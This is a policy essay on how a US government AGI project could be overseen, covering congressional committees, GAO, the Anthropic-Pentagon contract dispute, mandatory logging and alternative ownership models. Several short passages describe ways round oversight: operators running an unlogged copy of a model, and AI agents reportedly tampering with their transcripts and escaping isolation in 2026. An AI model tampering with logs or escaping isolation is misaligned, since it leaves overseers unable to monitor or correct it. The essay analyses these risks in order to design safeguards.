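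Several Democrats want something similar in a single chamber. Senator Ruben Gallego asked for a bipartisan select committee on 9 September, and Senator Ben Ray Luján did so on 24 September. According to Keith's *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (2026), Luján argued that AI "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane" and that working groups can't replace a lasting institution with its own expertise. His committee would hold hearings and recommend policy alongside the existing committees. His letter did not specify the committee's jurisdiction, so it is unclear whether it could demand a military project's records. On 20 November, the Associated Press reported in *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) that Senate Democrats were still debating how best to set up guardrails in the next Congress.

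There is a good case for giving oversight to a single committee. In June 2026, two members of the House, a Republican and a Democrat, released a 269-page draft AI law that would have had to go to as many as eight committees, so they split it into 11 bills. By mid-September, the bills assigned to the House Science Committee had cleared it, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One of the sponsors, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a vote in December, six months after the draft. A single committee would also be more practical for a secret project, because officials would have to give fewer people access.

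Congress's earlier working groups and committees on AI, however, produced little more than road maps and basic proposals, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. A select committee is usually temporary and has only the powers in the resolution that creates it. The atomic energy committee mattered because it had a permanent place in law, a right to information and control over bills. A joint select committee without these features would mostly hold hearings.

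Clearances would remain a weakness, because the executive branch grants them to congressional staff. A president who can't dismiss a committee's analyst might still be able to revoke her access to the project. The committee's members, who need no clearance, could then inspect the project themselves, but few of them could interpret a training log.

### A stronger GAO

Congress had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment until 1995, when it closed the office to save money. Since then, people who want Congress to understand technology better have tended to call for reviving the office or strengthening GAO. GAO, which set up a larger science and technology team in 2019, already has a legal right to agencies' records and long experience with the Defense Department, and it continues from one Congress to the next.

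GAO's usual methods are too slow for an AGI project. The staffing figures in its October audit were eight months old at publication. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, it grew fourfold in that time. GAO would need to station examiners at the project who could report to a committee within days.

GAO is also less protected from presidents than a committee is. Its head, the Comptroller General, serves for 15 years and only Congress can remove him, but the president nominates him. The last Comptroller General's term ended in December 2025. Trump's nominee is Eric Ueland, who has been a senior official in the White House budget office, and the Senate Committee on Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs' *Nominations* (2026) lists him for a hearing in November 2026. GAO regularly rules on whether that office has withheld money illegally. Congress can also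 weaken GAO. In 2025 House appropriators proposed cutting its budget roughly in half, though the final law did not make that cut.

Another dispute shows that placing an office in the legislative branch may not be enough to protect its head from removal. The Copyright Office is part of the Library of Congress, but Trump dismissed its head, Shira Perlmutter, in May 2025. In October 2026 his administration was still asking an appeals court to let it remove her (Lidgett, 2026, *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*). The Copyright Office makes rules that bind the public, so the government can argue that it does executive work. That argument would be much harder to make about an office that only investigated and reported to Congress.

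The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills, is probably the safest model. Leaders of the two chambers choose its director, either chamber can vote to remove the director, and the president has no part in either decision. A small technical office set up the same way could serve an AGI committee and outlast any one chair.

### Party loyalty

None of these designs makes legislators want to use their powers. Starr (2026), in *Guardrails for Democracy*, points out that the framers expected each branch to defend its own power against the others and did not expect Congress to give its power away. She considers the present Congress the worst case so far, which is a partisan judgement, but she traces the habit back through a century of presidents. Members often have more to fear from their own party's voters than from a stronger president. A committee led by the president's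 allies might receive a frightening test result and do nothing.

The remedy is to give the minority party rights it can use without the majority's consent. Germany's constitution, for example, requires the parliament's defence committee to investigate a military matter, with the powers of a formal inquiry, if a quarter of its members request it. The government's supporters can still outvote the opposition on the conclusions, but they can't block the investigation.

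The closest American rule is a 1928 law that lets any seven members of the House's main oversight committee request information from an agency. Members of both parties have used it when in the minority, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether they can sue to enforce a request. A law on AGI could give the committee's minority members the same documents as the majority, let a quarter of them summon the project's managers, and state plainly that they may sue if the managers refuse.

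## Limits on how the military uses the system

A model that passes a safety board's review could still carry out an unlawful order perfectly, so someone outside the chain of command also has to monitor what its operators intend to do with it.

### When nobody is left to refuse

On 3 December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Some commanders refused or stalled, and within hours lawmakers had entered the building and voted to end martial law. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from the research organisation Forethought, credits such refusals with probably preventing a greater catastrophe. It warns that this protection will weaken as AI systems take over the work of officers and officials, even if the systems are perfectly aligned.

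A simple model shows how much the number of people matters. Suppose that an unlawful order needs the cooperation of *n* people, and that each independently refuses with probability *p*. The chance that nobody refuses is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each person independently has a 5% chance of refusing an order, an order that needs 100 people has only a 0.6% chance of meeting no refusals. If AI systems do 90 of those jobs, the order needs ten people and that chance rises to 60%, even though each person is as likely to refuse as before. These figures are only illustrative, because real people influence each other and a leader can pick loyal subordinates or replace someone who refuses. Picking loyal subordinates also becomes easier when the leader needs fewer people.

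Large bureaucracies are also slow, which gives courts, journalists and legislators time to react. For example, prosecuting thousands of political opponents requires investigators to read their records and lawyers to draft the charges. Forethought argues that AI could remove much of this delay.

A coup is the extreme case, and no public evidence suggests that any army has handed enough jobs to AI to make one easy. In the near term, a leader might do things that officials would once have obstructed. In its article, Forethought ranks the danger as about as important as misalignment and says far fewer people work on it. Nobody can measure either danger well enough to confirm the ranking.

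### Two uses that Anthropic would not allow

A contract dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department is the best public evidence of how limits on military AI work in practice. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history. Anthropic's terms for the department were looser than its commercial terms, allowing, for example, offensive cyber operations. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human making the decision.

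In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that legislators had written surveillance law before AI changed what surveillance could do. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

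Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's executives on 24 February 2026. He called their concerns "understandable" but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department, and gave them until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If they refused, he said, he would designate the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

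Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. Congress created this power mainly to keep adversaries from sabotaging sensitive computer systems, and officials had reserved the label for companies tied to foreign adversaries.

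### Two courts and two answers

The department relied on two different statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's actions in March and ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it, and had not given the company a chance to respond before acting.

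She also found little support for the department's security argument. A memo by Undersecretary Emil Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. Anthropic showed that it can't access a model once the department has deployed it, and the government's lawyers stopped defending the claim. Michael had also emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, saying they were "very close" to a deal.

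The D.C. Circuit reviewed the designation under the other statute and declined in April to suspend it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as reluctant to manage how the department obtains AI "during an active military conflict". On 25 September they ruled two to one for the department.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security tasks that the contract allowed, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority accepted that the company might have noble intentions, but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The government had dropped its claim about tampering with deployed models. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's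 *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, saying that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

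The Washington ruling lets the department keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but does not bar the rest of the government from using it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, and Morse expects it to rehear this case too (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The court had apparently not decided whether to rehear the case by late November.

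Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic is "definitely" still a risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports his explanation that the company's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. Those limits are much broader than the two prohibitions in the California court's account. He may have been describing Anthropic's general terms, or the two sides may disagree about what counts as autonomous warfare.

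### Why the government might be right to refuse

The department maintains that it must be free to use any technology it acquires for any lawful purpose, without a private company dictating how, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. Much of this argument is persuasive. Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive, and Amodei wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. People who like Anthropic's limits might also dislike those of the next supplier, which could refuse to help defend a particular ally.

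A supplier's limits can also delay the military in an emergency. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage terms. But an officer who needed an exception during a missile attack would still have had to wait for an answer.

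These are good reasons not to sign a contract, but weaker reasons to punish a company that declines the department's terms. Judge Lin agreed that the department may choose its suppliers. In October, 17 former national security officials asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports their warning that developers may abandon safeguards if any safeguard the department dislikes can lead to a designation.

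The department's argument also depends on existing law setting suitable limits, which it may not do for surveillance. Agencies can buy some personal data, such as phone locations, from commercial brokers even when they might need a warrant to demand it from a phone company. An AGI could use such data to study the movements of millions of people one by one, which human analysts could never do. "All lawful uses" might therefore include much of what people ordinarily call mass surveillance.

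The best reply to the department is that elected legislators should set the limits. A law would apply to every supplier's model and to an AGI that the government built itself, which would have no supplier to object.

### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI published its national security principles on 8 July 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes three prohibitions that the company says are in its contracts with the department. Two closely resemble the limits that Anthropic refused to drop.

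| | Anthropic's final position, February 2026 | OpenAI's principles, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No mass domestic surveillance |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No directing of autonomous weapons systems |
| Other limits | Willing to drop most of them | No high-stakes automated decisions |
| Outcome | The department cancelled its contracts | OpenAI continues to work for the department |

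The resemblance is puzzling, because Hegseth had ordered in January that every AI contract allow "any lawful use". The department may have accepted limits from OpenAI that it refused from Anthropic. Or OpenAI's prohibitions may cover only what the law or the department's own policy already forbids, in which case officials gave up very little. The principles alone are not enough to tell which is true.

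The wording is also open to dispute. A model that picks targets for an officer to approve in a few seconds might not count as "directing" a weapon, and "mass" surveillance has no stated minimum size. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses. It says companies' role is to help inform such decisions, "not make them alone", which is closer to the department's view than Anthropic's position was.

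### Who would notice a breach

Neither company's terms achieve much if nobody can tell when the military breaks them. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic can't enforce its terms by technical means and can't see what the department asks Claude to do. Forethought notes that government contracts often require "zero data retention", meaning the company keeps no record of requests or answers. This requirement is reasonable, because a spy could steal any extra copy of a classified conversation. But it leaves the company dependent on a leak or a candid official to learn of a violation.

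Even asking how the military uses a system can count against its supplier. An Anthropic executive asked a defence software vendor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei later assured the department that the company did not object to that use, but Michael's memo still cited the questioning as evidence that Anthropic was a risk.

OpenAI and the department reportedly agreed on a technical "safety layer" as well as contract terms. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called it "safety theater". His opinion is not strong evidence, because he was criticising a rival that had just announced a deal with the customer he was losing. An outside body with access to the records could test his claim, and OpenAI's offer of training and tools for public overseers might help.

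According to the court record, the national security version of Claude has a monitor that scores requests for risk and records the scores. The monitor can't block anything and Anthropic can't see the scores, but the records are presumably on systems that the government or its contractors control. An overseer with a legal right of access could start with those records.

### The nuclear chain of command as a model

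*America's Superintelligence Project*, which Harris and Harris (2025) wrote for their company Gladstone AI, calls for "mechanisms, analogous to the nuclear chain of command", to ensure that no person or group can use superintelligence unchecked. Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists, including intelligence officers, AI researchers and constitutional lawyers. Most of the report concerns espionage and sabotage, but it lists oversight among the main problems a national project would have to solve.

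Launch officers in the US nuclear system must confirm that an order is authentic, and at least two of them must act together to fire a missile. The president, however, can order a launch without anyone else's consent. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him.

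A faithful copy of this system would protect an AGI from a rogue officer but leave the president in sole control of it. To achieve what Harris and Harris want, the project would need a second decision-maker whom the president can't dismiss, such as a judge.

The project would also need a short list of decisions that require two people's approval. A nuclear launch is a single, unmistakable event, but an AGI might carry out millions of tasks a day, too many for people to approve each one. The list could sensibly include using force inside the United States, searching Americans' data in bulk, retraining the model to obey different people, and turning off its record-keeping.

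### Rules that Congress could write

Forethought proposes limits on autonomous weapons that would make them harder to use against people at home. A Defense Department directive now governs these weapons, but a defence secretary could withdraw it at any time. Congress could instead require geofencing, software that stops a weapon from working outside a permitted area. It could also cap the autonomous force one person may command. If an officer could control at most 50 drones, a force of 5,000 would need 100 officers. If each officer had a 5% chance of refusing an unlawful order, as assumed earlier, the chance that none refused would again be 0.6%.

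Another proposal is law-following AI. Developers would train government systems to follow the law rather than just their instructions, so that a model would refuse a plainly unlawful order, as a conscientious officer might. Forethought lists several unanswered questions, including which laws a model should follow and how it should assess whether an action is likely to break them. An operator could also lie to the model, for example by claiming that a judge had approved a search. A model that wrongly refused to help stop an incoming missile could get people killed.

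Forethought also suggests a narrower rule that a government system must not help undermine the constitutional order. This would cause fewer false refusals, but someone would still have to define what undermining it means.

AIs would also vary less than people in what they refuse to do, because identical copies of a model tend to make the same choice. Thousands of copies will decline together if the training to refuse works, but none will if someone removes that training or finds a wording that gets around it. An overseer should therefore test the copies that the military actually uses, and retest them after every update.

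The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes it risky for a developer to add such refusals on its own, because the majority treated the restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude as a legitimate reason to exclude it. A developer would be much safer if Congress required the refusals. The government already specifies some AI behaviour through an executive order that requires its systems to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral.

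Forethought also wants someone to prepare a template for a government AI project that divides power, because officials in a crisis tend to adopt whatever plan already exists. The template might include boards with members from several institutions, mandatory outside audits, oversight that works with classified material, and guarantees that no single company controls all the technology.

The project's legal authority might also have a sunset clause, so that it ends on a fixed date unless Congress renews it. Without such a clause, Congress may need two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto and stop a project that the president supports. With one, either chamber could stop the project when the authority expires by not voting to renew it. However, legislators would be reluctant to let an AGI project lapse if they thought China was close behind.

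Forethought concedes that some of these rules could slow the military's adoption of AI, and that protecting a democracy is of little use if it then loses to a foreign rival. It therefore favours safeguards that only slightly limit what the systems can do. Logging meets that standard well, but requiring a second approval for urgent operations does less so.

### One unlawful order

Suppose a president expects to lose an election. An aide tells the general in charge of a military AGI to have it read the private messages of two million Americans without a court order and list the people most likely to organise protests.

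In the late 1960s, the US Army used more than a thousand plainclothes agents to watch protesters and political groups. Christopher Pyle, a former captain who had taught at the Army's intelligence school, exposed the programme in 1970, and Senate hearings followed. An AGI could replace nearly all of those agents, leaving far fewer people who might expose such a programme.

If a company supplied the model, its contract might forbid mass domestic surveillance. A worried engineer could then cite a written rule, and the company would have grounds to withdraw if it discovered a violation, but it probably would not see how the system was being used. If the contract allowed all lawful uses, government lawyers could write a secret opinion that the surveillance was lawful, as Justice Department lawyers did for President George W. Bush's warrantless surveillance programme after 2001. If the government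 had built the AGI itself, no supplier's contract would restrict its use.

A mandatory log would record the searches even if no one objected to them. Forethought wants such logs to count as federal records, which officials may not lawfully destroy at will. It also wants software to automatically report suspicious activity to a body such as the surveillance court or a congressional committee. Here, the software could look for searches of Americans' messages that had no matching court order.

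False alarms would be a problem. Suppose the AGI performs a million tasks on an ordinary day, ten of them unlawful, and the software catches nine of those but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Reviewers would receive about 1,009 alerts, fewer than 1% of them real. If the overseer had 25 staff, as the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board did in 2023, each would have to check about 40 alerts a day. Reviewers should still notice a search of two million people, because the number of alerts would jump, but they could easily miss a search of 200 carefully chosen opponents.

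The general could also avoid the log by running a second copy of the model on computers not connected to the log. An overseer with legal access to records of computing use might notice this. The model might also interfere with the log, as some of OpenAI's agents tried to do with their transcripts in 2026.

A second authoriser could stop the search before it began. Bush's programme shows the value and the limits of this check. The Attorney General had to certify regularly that the programme was lawful, and did so for more than two years. In March 2004 James Comey, the acting Attorney General, refused to sign because he thought part of the programme had no legal basis. Bush renewed it without his signature, but agreed to change it after Comey, the FBI director and other officials prepared to resign.

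Comey's refusal mattered because several senior people were ready to leave with him, and their resignations would have caused a scandal in an election year. An authoriser whom the president had chosen for loyalty would probably have signed. A judge would be harder to pressure, but the general could mislead the judge about whose messages he wanted, or claim the matter was too urgent to wait.

The outside overseer would be best placed to assemble the evidence. Its staff could compare the log with the court's orders, ask the authoriser what the general had told him, and interview the engineers in private. They might find that the court had approved surveillance of 300 people but the system had read the messages of two million. They could then tell a congressional committee, including the members who oppose the president.

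They would probably discover this only after the search had begun, when the president might already have the list. He could also dismiss the overseer's members or revoke their clearances, and his allies on the committee might do nothing. Since the department's leaders could try to alter the log, the overseer should receive every entry as the system makes it and keep a copy on secure computers that the department doesn't control. This copy gives spies another target, but without it the general could delete the evidence before anyone outside the department had read it.

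## Objections to a civilian overseer, and alternative ownership of the project

Officials could object that a civilian overseer slows the project, adds people who know its secrets and gives unelected experts power over elected leaders, even if the overseer's copy of the military AGI's logs makes abuses harder to hide. Some opponents of the project would also object, fearing that an overseer would make a reckless project look responsible. Other writers would build a check on abuses into the project's ownership, so that it doesn't depend entirely on inspectors.

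### The race with China

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has argued bluntly for speed. In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued on 9 January, he wrote that "speed wins", told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war", and asked for the newest commercial models to reach users within 30 days of public release. In a speech that month, he said delays in areas such as data sharing and contracting were now "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to the War Department. On 23 September, shortly before Chinese President Xi Jinping was due to arrive in the United States, Cameron Stanley, who runs the department's AI office, answered calls for a slowdown by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", MeriTalk reported.

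Suppose the United States is six months ahead of China, and an overseer takes three weeks at each of the four checkpoints that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes. The reviews would take 12 weeks, nearly half the lead. If the first country to build an AGI can use it to pull further ahead, the United States may never recover that time, and no American board would review China's system. The Townhall column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) adds that government agencies move at a "glacial pace" compared with AI.

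Much of the delay is avoidable. If the overseer's testers work beside the engineers and see results as they appear, each review might add three days instead of three weeks, and all the reviews together might take up about 7% of the lead. Accidents also cause delays. Even OpenAI's researchers lost the use of a model after the Hugging Face break-in.

GAO has similarly told the department that filling its vacant responsible-AI posts would help it adopt AI faster, Military Times reports. Commanders have good reason to hesitate before relying on a system that nobody monitors. GAO also surveyed officials on ten of the department's AI projects. Six had identified risks in using their systems in the field, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

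Stanley's phrase also describes a pause better than an inspector. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission owned the country's nuclear weapons factories while the arsenal grew more than a thousandfold. If Stanley is right that American companies are ahead and will stay ahead, the country can spare a few days at each checkpoint.

The disagreement that remains is about how to weigh two risks. A review is worth its delay if

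fall in the chance of disaster × harm from disaster > rise in the chance of losing the race × harm from losing.

Suppose a review makes loss of control one percentage point less likely and a Chinese victory two points more likely. The review is then worthwhile if losing control would be more than twice as bad as losing the race. That seems plausible, since an AGI that nobody controls could harm Americans and Chinese alike. But nobody can measure these quantities, and the objection that review helps China gets stronger as the American lead shrinks. The objection is most serious for a board that can stop the project for months and much less serious for inspectors who watch and report.

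Hegseth's campaign suggests that oversight should come from outside the department. He gave the Barrier Removal Board authority to waive any requirement not set by statute. The board, which meets monthly, could therefore waive an internal safety review but not one required by Congress.

### More people who know the secrets

Every cleared overseer is one more person whom a foreign intelligence service could recruit, blackmail or hack. Overseers would also be unusually valuable targets, because the access described earlier would show them the project's plans, test results and accidents, while an engineer may know only one part of the project. The worst leak would be of the model's weights, the numbers that a system learns in training. A spy who stole them would have the system itself and would not need to build it, as a spy with stolen bomb plans had to.

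The number of extra people matters less than it may seem. If each person with access independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year among *n* people is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

| Project staff | Chance of a leak without overseers | Chance with 25 overseers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.9% | 7.2% |
| 2,000 | 86.5% | 86.8% |

The 0.1% is an assumption, but for any small figure, twenty-five overseers add a lot of risk to a tiny research group and very little to a project the size of a company.

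The department has also decided that wide access is often worth the risk. Hegseth called data hoarding "a national security risk". In his January strategy, he planned to give three million staff access to leading AI models at all classification levels. He also let the chief AI officer order the release of any departmental data to cleared users with a valid purpose. Officials who refuse that office's requests must justify the refusal to an undersecretary within seven days. Congress could give an overseer the same right to request data, with the justification for any refusal going to a committee.

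The comparison has limits, because most of those three million people will use commercial models for ordinary work and none of them needs a copy of the weights. But an overseer doesn't need one either. Its testers could question the model on the project's own computers, without being able to copy it, and take away only their results. They could also look for security weaknesses that the project's managers would rather not report. Edward Snowden, who leaked to journalists, was a contractor rather than an overseer, and an engineer who can lawfully take her worries to a cleared outsider has less reason to take them to a journalist.

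### Respectability for a project that should not exist

Some critics think an AGI project would be too dangerous even with oversight. When the congressional commission on China recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024, Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, called it a "suicide race". In *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, Tegmark (2024) argues that a system better than people at general problem-solving would also be better at AI research, so it could improve and copy itself. He says that nobody knows how to control such a system, and that a race would leave no time to find out. He wants the United States to build "Tool AI" for industry, science and defence instead.

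If he is right, an inspector can only make the project look safe. Officials could tell Congress that independent experts were watching, while secrecy rules would prevent the experts from saying that the managers had ignored them. One precedent is the Interim Committee of 1945, whose eight civilian members recommended what the military already expected to do.

In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Matt Chessen, a former diplomat, and Craig Martell object to secrecy and centralisation rather than to AGI. Martell was the first head of the office that Stanley now runs, so he is not hostile to military AI. They argue that secret, military-led development would put power in a few hands and make the public suspicious. They compare it with nuclear power, which they say has killed only 11 people in the United States in 70 years but lost public trust partly because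 people associated it with weapons.

Chessen and Martell also doubt that the United States would win such a race. China is very good at the huge construction projects that AI now needs, and was adding five times as much electricity generation each year as the United States. They prefer a public, civilian-led programme like Apollo, which cost about the same share of national income as the Manhattan Project. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, likewise argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

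Tegmark's position now has support in Congress. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in September to pause advanced AI until safeguards exist, and that Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a ban on superintelligence. There is also mainstream suspicion that oversight may be only for show. The Hindustan Times reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer asked whether the White House's new Super Intelligence Force would protect anyone or was a public-relations exercise.

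But a project can begin without an overseer's approval. If critics stay away and the government goes ahead, only people who wanted the project will be inside it. A ban would also need inspectors to check that the armed forces were not breaking it in a classified data centre. Tegmark's supporters therefore also have a reason to want outsiders with security clearance and a right of entry.

The objection still rules out some designs. An advisory body that could not publish anything, even the fact that officials had refused it access, would probably do more for the project's reputation than for its safety, and people should decline to join it. The law could forbid officials to present an inspection as an approval, and let members announce that they had resigned over safety without giving the classified reasons. Capture would still be a risk, because members who come to admire the project may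 never want to resign.

### Who elected the overseer?

One objection to a civilian overseer is that its unelected members might block a project that an elected president and most of Congress supported. A government project already has a stronger claim to democratic legitimacy than a company's. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* contrasts AI with the atomic bomb on this point, complaining that AI has had no oversight from "a government representing the people". According to this objection, a state AGI project would restore democratic control, and adding unelected experts would weaken it.

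In a footnote to *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) cites the secrecy of the Manhattan Project as a reason to doubt that a national AGI project would stay under democratic control. He notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew the Manhattan Project existed, and that Harry Truman did not know about it as vice president. Voters can't judge a project they have never heard of, but an overseer could at least inform their representatives.

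An overseer created by statute also has a democratic mandate, since elected legislators chose its powers and can change them. Polls suggest that its caution might be popular. Townhall cites one from September in which most respondents, including Trump voters, favoured an immediate halt to superintelligence development, and another in which 63% thought that the technology could destroy humanity. Answers on unfamiliar subjects depend heavily on how the questions are worded, but no president could assume that voters had approved a secret AGI project.

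The objection is valid for self-appointed overseers. A private group funded by donors may investigate and criticise, but it has no right to forbid anything. The objection is another reason for Congress, rather than a board, to set the limit on risk.

Even a perfectly democratic American project would give no vote to most of the people it affected, since Americans are, as Bostrom points out, about 4.2% of the world's population. A different owner might fix this problem, which an American overseer could not.

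### A joint venture under a civilian agency

In May 2023, the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* proposed keeping the most dangerous work in civilian hands. The government would compel the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to join a public-private venture. Officials from the Energy Department, or another civilian agency such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, would supervise it. The companies would disclose their plans in confidence and work together on safety.

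The venture would sort research into three levels of risk. Companies could carry on freely with ordinary uses of existing models. Companies working on somewhat more powerful models would have to disclose their plans, accept outside audits and keep the weights private. Companies could train the most powerful models only in government-owned data centres with no connection to outside networks. Academics and other outside scientists would get facilities for studying how large models work.

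Proponents of this plan want the government to push ahead rather than slow down. It would spend billions of dollars on models larger than any company could profitably build, including some that might be dangerous, so that researchers first encounter the danger in a controlled setting. They contrast the Manhattan Project's cost of $24 billion in today's money with an upper estimate of $200 million for training GPT-4, then the leading model. If a system turned out to be uncontrollable, they argue, the country would at least have solid evidence for stopping.

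The plan depends on the isolation working, and isolation failed for OpenAI's agents in 2026. The same failure would be more dangerous with a much stronger system. The proposal is also out of date, because it put models "incrementally more powerful than GPT-4" in the middle level, and the leading developers passed that point long ago. The proponents expected to move the boundaries, but somebody would have to decide when, under pressure from companies that wanted the looser rules.

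Civilian ownership would not keep the armed forces out of the project. Under Hegseth's January strategy, the Pentagon will use the computing platform of the Energy Department's Genesis Mission. An Energy Department AGI could become a military one in much the same way. The Energy Department is also not naturally open to outside scrutiny, as its disputes with the nuclear safety board show, and the president can fire its secretary at will.

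### A project owned by several countries

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, proposes dividing ownership among governments. His model is Intelsat, the consortium that 11 countries founded in 1964 to build a worldwide satellite network. It was based in Washington, and members' votes depended largely on how much they invested and how much they used the system. Forethought published his proposal in January 2026 in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*. He presents it as work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

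The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. The group would exclude Taiwan, despite its chip factories, to make it easier for China to join later. Members would agree not to train the most advanced models outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to train them. Other countries that kept to the same limit would receive a share of the profits and restricted access to the models.

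| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Countries that respect the limits | 10% |
| Later investors, including companies | 23% |

Votes are allocated by equity, except that companies get none. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the vote and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). Major decisions include when to deploy a model, whether to release its weights, and which basic rules of behaviour developers train into it. MacAskill would use those rules to stop the AI from being loyal to any one person or country.

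The share split may leave a loophole. If companies bought all of the last 23% and only voting shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5% of the vote, slightly more than two-thirds. The founders' separate vote would then be the only check on the United States, and the draft treaty at the end of MacAskill's note omits that vote.

The other members also couldn't outvote the United States to stop the project, so MacAskill adds physical checks. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If the technology allows, each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and six would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. This would protect stored files well but a running model less well, because the computers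 need usable weights, and a government that seized a data centre might be able to extract them.

MacAskill has two main reasons for preferring a multinational project to one that the United States runs alone. Several countries together could build a longer lead over their competitors, giving them more time to pause if something went wrong. They would also be less likely to slide into dictatorship, since each would fear losing out to the others and insist on safeguards. But he acknowledges that bureaucracy could slow the project enough for it to fall behind, or lead to dangerous mistakes, and that secrets would be harder to keep among more participants.

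The US government would have to want this arrangement. MacAskill thinks it might, in return for money, foreign talent and guaranteed chip supplies. The other countries could also threaten to withhold the machines that make advanced chips. He concedes such threats are far from politically realistic today. They would be credible only if governments expected AI to start improving itself very quickly, and he thinks American leaders probably will not expect this.

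### A company that anyone can own

Bostrom would leave AGI with one or more publicly traded companies whose shares people all over the world could buy. No government would own the companies, but the host government, probably the American one, would set safety rules and could forbid a product or halt development. In return, it would promise not to nationalise them. Bostrom calls the present situation an imperfect version of this model, so it would require less institutional change than the alternatives.

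Control of the company could be spread unevenly. In Bostrom's illustration, some shares carry one vote, some ten and some a thousand. Anybody could buy the first kind, while the others might be reserved for founders or for citizens of countries that accept common safety rules. A single foreign country might own up to 20%. Rivals such as China would then have some reason to want the company to succeed, though Bostrom doesn't expect this alone to make them give up their own projects.

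He argues that even this would be fairer than an American state project, citing the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). If all Americans had an equal stake in a national project and foreigners had none, the coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates that it is 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's shareholdings. The comparison treats a share as equivalent to a vote, which makes the company look fairer than it is, because a poor American can vote against a president but may own no shares.

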